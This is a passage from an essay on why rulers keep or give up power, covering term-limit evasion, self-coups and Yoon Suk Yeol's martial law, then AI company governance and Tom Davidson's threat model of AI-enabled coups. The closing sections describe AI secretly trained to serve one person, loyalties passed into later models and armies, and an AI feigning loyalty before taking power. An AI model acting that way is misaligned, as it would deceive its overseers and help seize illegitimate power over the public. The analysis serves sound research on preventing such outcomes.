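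None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because anyone can easily see when a president has broken a term limit. Changing the rule may also help a president think well of himself, much as flipping a coin did for the students who then took the better task anyway.

Popular resistance stopped most of the attempts that failed. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to the legislature. The only court that stopped a president was Colombia's, which in 2010 blocked Álvaro Uribe from running for a third term, four years after he had got around the previous limit. Courts helped the president in about 30 percent of the successful attempts.

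Well-known cases since 2018 mostly look similar. China removed its presidential term limit, and Xi Jinping began a third term in 2023. Alpha Condé of Guinea used a new constitution to win a third term in 2020, but soldiers overthrew him the next year. In El Salvador, judges friendly to Nayib Bukele let him run again in 2024, and the legislature abolished term limits the year after. In Senegal, by contrast, the Constitutional Council stopped an attempt to postpone the 2024 election, and President Macky Sall left office that April. These are only prominent examples, so they can't be used to update the 26 percent.

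In the United States, the Trump Organization has sold "Trump 2028" merchandise, and *The Twice and Future President* (Mulholland, 2025) notes that President Donald Trump has seemed open to a third term. The Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Versteeg and colleagues did not count Trump's earlier jokes about staying in office, and under their definition, remarks and merchandise alone would not be an attempt.

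### Self-coups

A leader who can't change the rules may break them. In Asia Times in December 2024, the political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright reported 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945. More than four in five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups. Over half of the attempts targeted the legislature or the courts, and about 40 percent were efforts to undermine an election or keep its winner out of office. The 46 include Trump's pressure on officials to overturn the 2020 result, but not Evo Morales's evasion of a term limit in Bolivia, which the country's courts approved.

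Self-coups are still rare. If we assume a rough average of 50 democracies in the world between 1945 and 2024, the 46 attempts amount to about one for every 86 years of democratic government, and a leader who served five years had about a 6 percent chance of making one. That is much lower than the 26 percent for presidents at their term limit, perhaps because most elected leaders can hope to stay in power longer by legal means.

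Researchers disagree about what counts as a self-coup. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) lists 147 self-coups from 1950 to 2022 and another 90 incidents that didn't fully meet its criteria. The list includes rulers who were never democratically elected, which helps explain why it is so long. With 90 doubtful cases and 147 clear ones, any precise rate depends heavily on the definition used.

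Leaders whose self-coups fail usually lose office. According to Chin and Wright, only one, Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic, stayed in office for more than another year, and he had to agree to a new election in which he wouldn't be a candidate.

### Yoon Suk Yeol's martial law

Little in Yoon Suk Yeol's early career suggested that he would try to overthrow South Korea's constitution. Novinite's *South Korea Sentences Former President Yoon to Life in Prison* (2026) reports that he made his name fighting corruption and had a role in the case against an earlier president, Park Geun-hye. South Korean presidents serve a single five-year term. None had tried to extend it since the country became a democracy in 1987, according to Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea*. Yoon's term would have ended in May 2027.

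By late 2024 he was in serious political trouble. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, lists three immediate triggers for martial law: investigations of his wife, conspiracy theories about election fraud, and pressure from an opposition that had won that year's parliamentary election by a landslide.

Courts have found that Yoon sent drones over Pyongyang in about October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law at home. His lawyers said the flights were a response to balloons full of rubbish from the North, according to the Los Angeles Times.

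On the evening of 3 December, Yoon called 11 members of his Cabinet to his office. Several later testified that he told them his plan without asking for their views. He declared martial law at about 10:30 pm, according to *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*. The military command then banned political activity, took control of the media and allowed arrests without warrants. The Los Angeles Times' *Former South Korean president receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026) reports that the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, told military counterintelligence to arrest 14 leading politicians, including the speaker of parliament and Lee Jae Myung, who is now president.

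Just after 1 am, all 190 lawmakers who had reached the chamber, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it at about 4:30 am. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience* argues that the troops might have arrested the lawmakers before the vote if citizens had not delayed them.

Yoon has given several reasons for declaring martial law, and they are all versions of the lesser-evil argument, in which he presents himself as preventing something worse. On the night he declared it, he said he was protecting the country from "anti-state forces" sympathetic to North Korea. In court he said that he was resisting a "legislative dictatorship", and that he had only wanted to alert the public and would have respected a vote against him. In his final statement to the appeals court in November 2026,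 he called martial law a warning to the opposition.

The claim that it was only a warning is hard to believe, because a president ready to accept parliament's vote would have had no reason to send soldiers to prevent it. Prosecutors said his real motive was a lust for power. In February 2026, a district court found that he had tried to seize parliament, arrest his opponents and hold unchecked power indefinitely. Even so, he may have sincerely believed that the opposition was ruining the country.

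The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. His seven-year sentence, which is final, was for bypassing his Cabinet, falsifying and then destroying the martial law proclamation, and using presidential guards to resist arrest. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut his sentence in the drone case from 30 years to 23. In the appeal against his life sentence, prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty. The ruling is due on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

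Chin and Wright found it very unusual that Yoon acted without first winning over the leaders of his own party. He seems to have badly overestimated how many people would go along with him. A more careful president with the same aims might have seen that he would fail, done nothing and retired with a reputation for respecting the constitution.

### What leaders promised beforehand

The closest thing in this record to a stated refusal of power is a promise to leave on time, and some leaders have kept that promise. When supporters of Brazil's Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva proposed an amendment that would have let him seek a third consecutive term, he said no, and he left when his second term ended. Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz of Mauritania said in 2016 that he had no plans to remove the term limit. Members of his party petitioned for an amendment, but he stepped down in 2019.

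Other rulers broke promises to step down. Yoweri Museveni of Uganda campaigned in 2001 on a promise that his next term would be his last. Parliament removed the presidential term limit in 2005, and he was still president 20 years later. Alassane Ouattara of Côte d'Ivoire told parliament in March 2020 that he wouldn't run again. His chosen successor died that July, and Ouattara ran and won. He may well have been sincere in March, but his promise depended on having a successor he approved of.

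Jerry Rawlings of Ghana left office on time but later admitted that he had wanted to stay. According to Versteeg and colleagues, he said he never pursued the idea because he knew it wouldn't succeed. Judged only by his conduct, he would seem as willing to give up power as Lula.

We can't tell from these examples how often leaders keep such promises, because people abroad are much more likely to hear about and remember the broken ones. Many of the kept promises are also weak evidence that a leader would give up power willingly, because they came from presidents who could not have stayed anyway. To estimate how well a promise predicts that a leader will leave, researchers would have to collect every such statement before the leaders' terms ended, and compare leaders who promised to leave with leaders in similar countries who said nothing.

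### Leaders who never had the chance

Rawlings's admission also shows why 26 percent isn't the share of presidents who would keep power if they could. The right denominator is the number who had a real chance to stay, and nobody knows what it is. Let c be the share of presidents who had such a chance, and w the share of those who would take it. If nobody tries without a chance, the share who try is

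c × w = 0.26

If every president could have stayed, w is 26 percent. It rises to 52 percent if only half of them could, and to 87 percent if only three in ten could. The record is therefore compatible both with most presidents being willing to leave and with nearly all of them wanting to stay.

The assumption that nobody tries without a chance is too strong, since a third of the attempts failed. Some of those presidents may have had no real chance, and counting them as if they did overstates w. But c is probably well below 1. If half of the presidents outside the strongest democracies tried to stay, and they made nearly all of the 60 attempts, then about 120 of the 234 terms ended in those countries. The other 114 or so ended in strong democracies, where almost nobody tried. Presidents there may be more principled, but they also faced courts, parties and voters likely to stop them.

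Counts of coups have the same problem. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups of all kinds between 1945 and early 2026, 408 failed attempts, and 281 conspiracies that never became attempts. The success rate is 54 percent without the conspiracies and 41 percent with them. It would be lower still if anyone could count the officers who considered a coup and decided it was hopeless. Similarly, the high success rate of self-coups doesn't mean that a typical president could carry one out, because, as Chin and Wright point out, leaders presumably don't try unless they expect to win.

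The sample is skewed in other ways. People who win high office may already differ from everyone else. Versteeg and colleagues could include only countries with term limits, which leaves out monarchs and dictators who had no set date to leave. A president who evades one limit may soon reach another and appear in the data twice, as Uribe does, while a president who leaves for good appears once.

### Why some rulers leave

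It is hard to compare the rulers' characters from this record, but easier to see which circumstances made them more likely to leave. A clear deadline seems to help, because opponents know when to mobilise and rulers find it harder to make excuses for staying. The early Roman dictators had no reliable calendar limit, but their tasks were usually narrow enough for others to see when they had finished.

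A term limit may work better if it isn't final. *Constitutional End Games* (Dixon and Landau 2020) argues that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey a limit that lets them return after some time out of office. Brazil's limit, for example, allowed Lula to win the presidency again in 2022. But a president may leave office and keep power through a successor. Vladimir Putin reached Russia's limit in 2008, went on running the country while Dmitry Medvedev was president, and returned to the presidency in 2012. Still, even a hand-picked successor is hard to control. Of the six presidents who relied mainly on this strategy, only two succeeded.

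Rulers also leave because other people make them. *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?*, by Hern and Jacob, examines 105 elections between 1995 and 2024 in which a leader who was weakening democracy, or that leader's party, sought another term. The incumbents lost 41 percent of these elections in countries that were still democracies and 16 percent in countries that were already autocracies. Opponents therefore have a much better chance of removing such a leader while the country is still a democracy. A leader removed this way hasn't refused power, so his departure isn't evidence that he would give up power nobody could take from him.

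Whether rulers give up power may depend as much on what they expect to happen to them afterward as on anything else. Suppose a president values keeping power at 100 and going to prison at 0, and would go to prison if he tried to stay and failed. If he expects a comfortable retirement, which he values at 60, he should try to stay only if his chance of success is above 60 percent. If he expects his successor to prosecute him and so values leaving at only 20, any chance above 20 percent is enough. Harsh sentences for failed self-coups, like Yoon's, will therefore deter presidents much better if those who leave on time can expect to be safe.

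Rulers who give up power can't always expect to avoid prison. Abdel Aziz handed Mauritania to an old ally, fell out with him, and was sentenced to five years for corruption in 2023. An appeals court raised the sentence to 15 years in 2025. He may have deserved it, but other presidents will have noticed that he kept his promise to leave office and went to prison. South Korea has convicted several former presidents, and Yoon's wife was under investigation when he declared martial law. A court has since sentenced her to 20 months for bribery.

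## What AI leaders have said and done about control

We only know that Jerry Rawlings wanted to stay in office because he later admitted it. AI company leaders have left better records of their private reasoning. In 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the case brought hundreds of pages of emails, texts and diaries into court. In some of these documents, people who expected to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a human, argued over which of them should control it.

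Wanting control of a company is different from seeking absolute power. A founder may want most of the votes so that investors can't fire him or sell the business. Even with every vote, he has to obey courts and regulators, and his staff and customers can leave. Insisting on majority control may therefore be only weak evidence that a founder would take absolute power. As an invented example, suppose 30 percent of founders would take it, and that 90 percent of those founders and 60 percent of the rest insist on majority control. Among the founders who insist, about 39 percent would take absolute power, which is not much higher than the 30 percent among all founders.

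Control of a company could become absolute power if the company built a superintelligence that nobody else could match. Whoever was in charge at the time might only have to keep that power rather than pursue it. So it matters whether anyone else could take control from them before then.

### The 2017 negotiation

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders feared that Google would build AGI first, and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, might control it. At first they didn't plan to share control very widely themselves. In June 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to Elon Musk that a foundation should own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Five people, including the two of them, would decide what that meant in unclear cases.

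By the summer of 2017, the founders thought they needed billions of dollars for computing power, and they agreed with Musk that a for-profit company was the way to raise it. They then had to decide who would control the company. OpenAI (2024) published many of the emails from this negotiation while it was fighting Musk's lawsuit, so it had a strong incentive to choose ones that made him look bad. But the emails record what he and the others wrote at the time.

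On 4 September Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, told co-founder Greg Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60 percent of the shares. On 13 September Musk described the board he wanted in an email to Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder. Musk would have the right to appoint four directors, and Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would have three seats. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", he wrote, "but this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 people, or 16 if it really ended up "deciding the fate of the world". With 16 members, he would have a quarter of the votes, the least he felt comfortable with. He added that if everyone else they had invited onto the board was against them, "we should probably lose".

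Musk's promise to give up power was more specific than most, since he said how far his share of the votes would fall. But he also wanted a rule that new directors could join the board only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. With four of the first seven seats, his side could have blocked every newcomer, so he would have lost his majority only if he chose to. He may not have noticed this. He wrote that he was very tired, and that in his experience sensible boards almost never fight over a single vote.

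A week later, on 20 September, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts", signed by himself and Brockman. They wrote that they had been about to commit the day before when they realised they had made a mistake. They had kept quiet about several concerns because they feared losing Musk and Altman as partners.

Their main concern was that Musk's terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that he had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, but had shown during the negotiation that "absolute control is extremely important" to him. As an example, they said he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he also said he hated being a chief executive.

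Sutskever and Brockman feared that as the company got closer to AGI, Musk would choose to keep control "despite current intent to the contrary". They did not accuse him of lying. Yudkowsky had the same worry about the sincere young revolutionary. Musk had apparently told Sutskever and Brockman that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because once the company was really on track to build AGI, it would matter much more than any individual in it.

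They then said they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". For the same reason, they thought the company's rules shouldn't let Musk become a dictator either, especially when other arrangements could prevent it. Their argument depends only on whether Musk could have become a dictator, not on whether he would have.

They also wrote that they hadn't been able to fully trust Altman's judgment because they didn't understand what he was trying to achieve. They didn't know why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and said his reasons for wanting it had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. But they credited him with standing his ground on the long-term control of AGI when they had been ready to ignore it. They admitted they had let the prospect of making money within two or three years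 influence them.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough. He said they could start something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their startup. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Musk later proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, and he left the board in February 2018. OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control in 2019.

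Musk may have had innocent reasons for his terms. He expected to provide much of the money, and big investors commonly ask for control. He also thought OpenAI was losing to Google, and may have believed that only a company with one clear leader could catch up. That is a version of the lesser-evil argument, and his co-founders accepted part of it, since they also feared what Hassabis might do.

Sutskever and Brockman's refusal to give Musk control is some of the best evidence of restraint in the AI industry. They risked losing their main funder, and they told Musk they would give up equity and personal control and make themselves easy to fire if working with him required it. But refusing to give someone else power is easier than refusing it for oneself, and turning Musk down left them and Altman in charge.

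### What the trial added

Altman testified in May 2026 that Musk had first suggested taking 90 percent of OpenAI's equity, and that the figure later fell but was always a majority (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). He also described a "hair-raising moment" when someone asked Musk what would happen to OpenAI if he died, and Musk replied that he might pass it on to his children.

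If Altman remembered this correctly, it is hard to reconcile with Musk's promise that his control would shrink quickly. But it may have been an offhand answer to an awkward question, and Altman was a defendant with a lot to lose. Musk's lawyer challenged Altman's honesty, citing seven former OpenAI officials who had said he wasn't trustworthy. Altman replied that he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessman. The demand for a majority is better established than the 90 percent, because Zilis wrote about it at the time.

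Musk argued that he had given $38 million to a charity and that Altman and Brockman had turned it into a business for their own benefit. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) quotes him telling the court, "I was a fool." OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations came with no promise that it would stay a nonprofit, and that he had pushed for a for-profit company himself. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Brockman's stake is now worth about $30 billion. That doesn't show why Brockman turned Musk down in 2017, when OpenAI was a small laboratory short of money.

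The court never decided whether Altman broke a promise or whether Musk wanted too much control. On 18 May a nine-person advisory jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding and dismissed his claims. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

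Musk's later conduct suggests he was still interested in controlling OpenAI. In February 2025, a group led by his AI company, xAI, made a formal offer to take it over. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that an offer from for-profit investors seemed to contradict the spirit of Musk's lawsuit. Instead of seeking control, Musk may have wanted to raise the price investors would have to pay the nonprofit, or to get in a competitor's way.

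### Altman and the board that could fire him

Altman said for years that it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him, according to *OpenAI 13 Altman at TED and OpenAI cutting corners on safety*, a critical commentary. The board fired him in November 2023, but he was back within days, and two of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

The dispute was partly about who sat on the board. Toner had co-written a paper that seemed to criticise OpenAI, and Altman approached other directors one by one about replacing her. *OpenAI facts from a weekend* reproduces an account in which the directors compared what he had told them, and some felt he had falsely claimed that others supported her removal. Someone familiar with Altman's side said he admitted having been "ham-fisted". If those directors were right, he was trying to weaken the body that he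 had said should be able to remove him.

Altman could not dismiss any director by himself, so the critical commentary goes a little too far in concluding that he can fire the board but the board cannot fire him. Texts from that weekend, described in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*, show him pleading to attend board meetings and the directors refusing. He got his job back because most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which would have left the board with little to oversee.

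This fits Hume's point that rulers depend on the cooperation of the people they rule. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to control the company, but they needed the employees to go along with them, and the employees refused. Dependence on other people helped to remove Ceauşescu and stop Yoon, whereas the OpenAI board's dependence on the staff helped a leader to return. The staff would have much less influence if AI did most of their work.

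Fighting a dismissal is also normal. Altman may have thought the board had made a serious mistake, and many of his employees clearly did, although some also had a lot of money at stake. A leader can sincerely believe that a board should be able to fire him and still think a particular firing was wrong. But a board has little control over a leader who accepts only the dismissals he agrees with.

Altman returned without a board seat and regained one a few months later. *OpenAI the board expands* judged that he was firmly back in control of the company, but pointed out that the other new directors had no known strong ties to him and might not take his side in another crisis.

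### The ring of power

At the TED conference in April 2025, the interviewer Chris Anderson showed Altman a picture of Tolkien's Ring and raised Musk's claim that the Ring had corrupted Altman. Altman asked for examples, and Anderson mentioned OpenAI's move towards a for-profit structure. Altman conceded that he wasn't the same person as before, but said the change had been gradual and he didn't feel any different.

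Altman's answer was fairly candid but not reassuring. If power changes people slowly, they would have trouble noticing the change. We would expect the same answer from someone power had corrupted and from someone who had simply got older.

The critical commentary on the interview offers eight examples of its own. Among them, Altman supported regulation and then changed his mind, and OpenAI promised a safety team a fifth of its computing power, never delivered it, and later dissolved the team. Several are broken promises, so they matter for how far we should trust his other promises. But a chief executive might also do most of these things to keep up with competitors, even without any special love of power. The commentary accepts that Altman isn't mainly after money.

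In April 2026, after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, Altman wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things", as quoted in PC Gamer's *'It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it'*. By the ring he meant the dangerous idea of "being the one to control AGI", not AGI itself. He proposed sharing the technology widely and keeping democratic institutions in charge. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to be "a voice and a stakeholder, but not to have all the power".

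Two weeks later Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, promised that OpenAI would resist letting AI "consolidate power in the hands of the few", and said that AI laboratories shouldn't make the key decisions alone. These stated refusals are clearer than most, but OpenAI could keep to them and still have far more power than any other company, as long as it didn't have all of it.

Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* compares Altman's words about democracy with OpenAI's lobbying. The company opposed a California bill on AI safety standards, lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act, and backed an Illinois bill that would have limited its liability for serious harm. The columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, admits that lobbying is to some extent part of the democratic process. A company can also support regulation in general and think a particular bill is bad.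 But laws are one of the main ways a democracy could overrule OpenAI, so its record on bills is better evidence of whether it would accept being overruled than its stated principles are.

More encouragingly, OpenAI dropped the part of its restructuring plan that would have freed its business from the nonprofit's control. It did so in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Later that year it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a wider good against its investors' interests. OpenAI's lawyers say the nonprofit's board still runs the company. This shows that public officials could still change what the company did, but not that its leaders would have kept the nonprofit in charge if nobody had objected.

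### Who controls the companies now

The leading AI companies give their founders very different amounts of control.

| Company | Who has the most control | Who could remove its leader |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation | The board, which tried in 2023 and failed |
| Anthropic | A trust that elects most directors, and seven founders with 50.1% of general shareholder votes | The board |
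| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes | In practice, nobody without his consent |
| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX, which now owns it | In practice, nobody without his consent |
| Google DeepMind | Its parent company, Alphabet, whose founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held most of the votes | Alphabet |

Hassabis, whom OpenAI's founders feared in 2017, has less formal control over his laboratory than Musk or Zuckerberg has over theirs. This is weak evidence about his character, since he sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, years before anyone knew how much it would matter.

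Anthropic's arrangement is the newest and most complicated. In November 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making the decisions about AI (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). A year later Anthropic sold shares to the public on terms that left its founders with a majority of the votes on most shareholder matters.

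The founders exercise that majority through a company that holds a single special share. Each of the seven has one vote on how to use it, so any four can decide. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) stresses that nobody can outvote the seven together. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the arrangement to Zuckerberg's and Musk's. One difference is that Amodei can't use the special share alone. Even with the support of his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, he would need the votes of two of the other five founders.

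The founders' share also doesn't let them choose most of the board. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five independent trustees, elects and removes a majority of the directors, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. The founders can vote on the remaining directors and on shareholder proposals. So if the trustees are independent, they could replace most of the directors, and the new board could replace Amodei. Nobody knows whether that would work in a crisis, and OpenAI's board also had the legal power to remove its chief executive.

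Anthropic's innocent explanation is that investors might otherwise push it to put profit before safety, or that someone dangerous might buy control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that once most of the founders have left and their special share no longer exists, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. A hostile buyer would then need at least two rounds of elections to replace most of the directors. But these protections would work equally well against good owners, and none of them gives the public a vote.

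### Handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 AI leaders began arguing about whether people should keep control at all. On 25 November, Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will and should hand authority to superintelligent AI. Yeni Safak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* says the report relied on people familiar with internal discussions, and that Anthropic disputed it. A spokesperson said Amodei had consistently supported human oversight and that the company trains Claude to preserve it.

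Two of Anthropic's rivals had already spoken publicly against people giving up control to AI, though neither named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said that curing cancer in exchange for losing all agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

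Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Even if that were true, he argued, it wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. He thought the same argument applied "word for word" to government by AI. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes him as saying he had also written against AI laboratories usurping power, which would include a laboratory that seized power and gave it to an AI.

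Some of Amodei's earlier remarks sound different. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders", giving orders to humans and other AIs. In a February 2026 New York Times interview, quoted in The Straits Times, he said that when lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The first remark is a forecast, which doesn't show that he wants it to happen. He explains remarks like the second by saying that letting AI drive a car or design a drug is very different from letting it govern. The distinction is reasonable, but a long series of narrow tasks could eventually add up to a large part of government. Newsweek reports that Axios stood by its story.

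Whether handing power to an AI means giving it up depends on who controls the AI. If a government let Claude make its decisions, the company that trains Claude might gain a great deal of influence. Keeping humans in charge leaves open which humans would have the power. Wang, for example, works for a company in which one man has most of the votes. All of these leaders also sell competing products to a public that is increasingly afraid of AI, so their statements are weak evidence about what any of them would do with a superintelligence.

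### Asking for limits

AI leaders have also asked others to restrain them. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. Altman agreed and said OpenAI would do the same, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that racing ahead regardless of the consequences "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes.

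In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a law that would require companies to assess the risks of their models and let outsiders test them. The government could block models it found unsafe. The law might also require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Anthropic had already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safety.

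The head of a leading company rarely asks the government to take the power to stop the company's main product. Someone planning to seize power would have little reason to invite outsiders into the building or strengthen the institutions most able to stop him, so doing these things is better evidence of restraint than saying one doesn't want power.

But limits on everyone can benefit the company that is ahead. A company with a ten-week lead over its nearest rival would keep that lead if everyone waited six weeks, but would have only four weeks left if it waited alone. The cost of complying with shared limits may also drive smaller competitors away. Anthropic's own delay is therefore more convincing than its proposals, although six weeks is a small sacrifice. Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown and said that Meta had delayed an AI agent over safety concerns without demanding that its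 rivals do the same.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts Amodei's point that competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei's own company is winning the race. Karpf argues that people should take Amodei's warnings just seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power. This is fair whether or not Amodei is sincere. If the danger is as great as he says, that is a reason for others to check his company, but a poor reason to give him more say in how they do it.

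Amodei also refuses to stop. He thinks a pause is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He hopes Anthropic can pull other companies towards safer practices, but admits that this works better if Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that when Anthropic races to superintelligence to set an example, it encourages others to race too. Amodei's reasoning is the lesser-evil argument again, and it gives even a cautious leader a reason to stay ahead as long as anyone worse is behind him.

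The proposed law would restrict what AI companies do with their models, but not who controls the companies. Evaluators inside a company might notice if its leaders secretly trained a model to obey them, and if the evaluators reported it, a government with the power to block the model could act. Until such a law exists, Anthropic can withdraw the evaluators' access and end its voluntary delays whenever it likes.

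## How likely the people who control advanced AI are to seek power

Because voluntary limits are so easy to drop, the risk depends partly on what AI company leaders would do if nothing stopped them. A power grab, meaning an illegitimate seizure of power by one person or a small group, requires someone who gets the opportunity, is willing to take it, and succeeds. For any one person, the chance is

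P(power grab) = P(opportunity) × P(willing, given the opportunity) × P(success, given an attempt)

A stated refusal is evidence about willingness, but it tells us nothing about opportunity or success.

Tom Davidson studies AI-assisted coups at the research institute Forethought. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), he guessed that the United States has about a 10 percent chance of such a coup, a figure he called "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that only a few companies would develop superintelligence, and that little would constrain the people in charge of it. He was less sure that any of these people would ever do something truly outrageous, or that it would work, and gave each of these about a 40 percent chance.

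Multiplying the two gives 16 percent, so an overall estimate of 10 percent requires the opportunity to arise about five times in eight. Davidson then wondered whether 10 percent was too low, because either a company or the government could carry out a coup. If each had a 16 percent chance and the two were independent, the chance of at least one coup would be 29 percent. But using 20 percent instead of 40 for both steps would give only 4 percent for each route. Four months earlier, Davidson had declined to give 80,000 Hours an estimate, saying only that he wasn't confident the chance was below 1 percent.

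His 40 percent estimate for doing something outrageous also reflects more than character. It allows for the possibility that the world introduces better checks in time, and it covers every executive who might get a chance.

### How AI could help someone seize power

In April 2025, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to take over a country. They worry about AI systems that obey one person instead of the law, systems that secretly serve someone, and a few people having much better AI than everyone else.

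A head of state is the most obvious person to try to seize power with advanced AI. Self-coups often involve years of struggle with courts, legislatures and rivals, as in Venezuela. A leader with far better AI than his opponents could outmanoeuvre them more easily, and could use it to replace officials and soldiers who might object. Davidson told AXRP that current American law might allow the military to program robot soldiers simply to follow the president's instructions. He thinks the risk is greater in countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, because their leaders have fewer checks on their power left to remove.

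The head of an AI company has no army, so he would need to gain control of someone else's. Davidson's main worry here is that someone inside the company could train its AI to serve him while it seemed to work normally for everyone else. If that AI helped build later models, it could make them serve him too, until governments and armies depended on AI that he secretly controlled. 80,000 Hours adds that a company or country with a big lead in hacking might break into military systems directly, and that one with a long enough monopoly on the best AI might grow richer than the rest of the world combined.

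The company route has serious obstacles. Davidson expects hundreds of specialised systems, rather than a single chatbot, to control an army's different weapons. A plotter would need hidden influence over enough of them while military contractors and security staff looked for flaws. The plotter would also have to trust his own AI, which might pretend to be loyal, help him take power, and then take it from him. A plotter who understood this risk might hold back, although Davidson expects many companies to release their systems widely without worrying much about it.

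A successful power grab might involve no fighting. Someone who controlled an automated army could make sure his opponents knew it, then dictate terms to them.

### Doing without helpers

A plotter without robots needs other people, but a tenth of the army can be enough if the rest stay out of the way. In *Seizing Power*, a book Davidson summarised for AXRP, Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid killing one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to make victory look certain. They may capture a radio station and announce that they have won, or call the senior officers together, declare that everyone present supports the coup, and see whether anybody objects.

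But several people have to know about the plan before then, and any of them could report it. In the Amsterdam obedience experiment, about 9 percent of students reported the experimenter. If each member of a plot had the same chance of reporting it and decided independently, a plot with 20 members would stay secret about 14 percent of the time, and one with three members about 74 percent. Someone working alone with AI would have no human accomplices who could report him.

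Human helpers probably give less protection than these figures suggest, because plotters choose people they trust and can test their loyalty with small steps first. Davidson and his interviewer at 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin, discuss how Volkswagen fitted cars with software that made them run more cleanly during official tests than on the road. Many engineers and managers must have gone along with this, even though it was plainly illegal. Wiblin also suggests that conspirators could agree to let an AI monitor them for signs of betrayal, which would make even a large plot safer to join.

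Human soldiers can still make a coup fail by hesitating, as they did in Seoul. With AI soldiers, hesitation might help the plotter instead. Davidson points out that if 10 percent of an automated army were secretly loyal to one person and the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10 percent could win. So even if most military AI refuses to join a coup, something still has to stop the AI that does join.

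### How a person becomes willing

Wiblin told Davidson that American executives and politicians don't usually stage coups, and that most of them grew up believing violent seizures of power are wrong. He asked why AI would change that.

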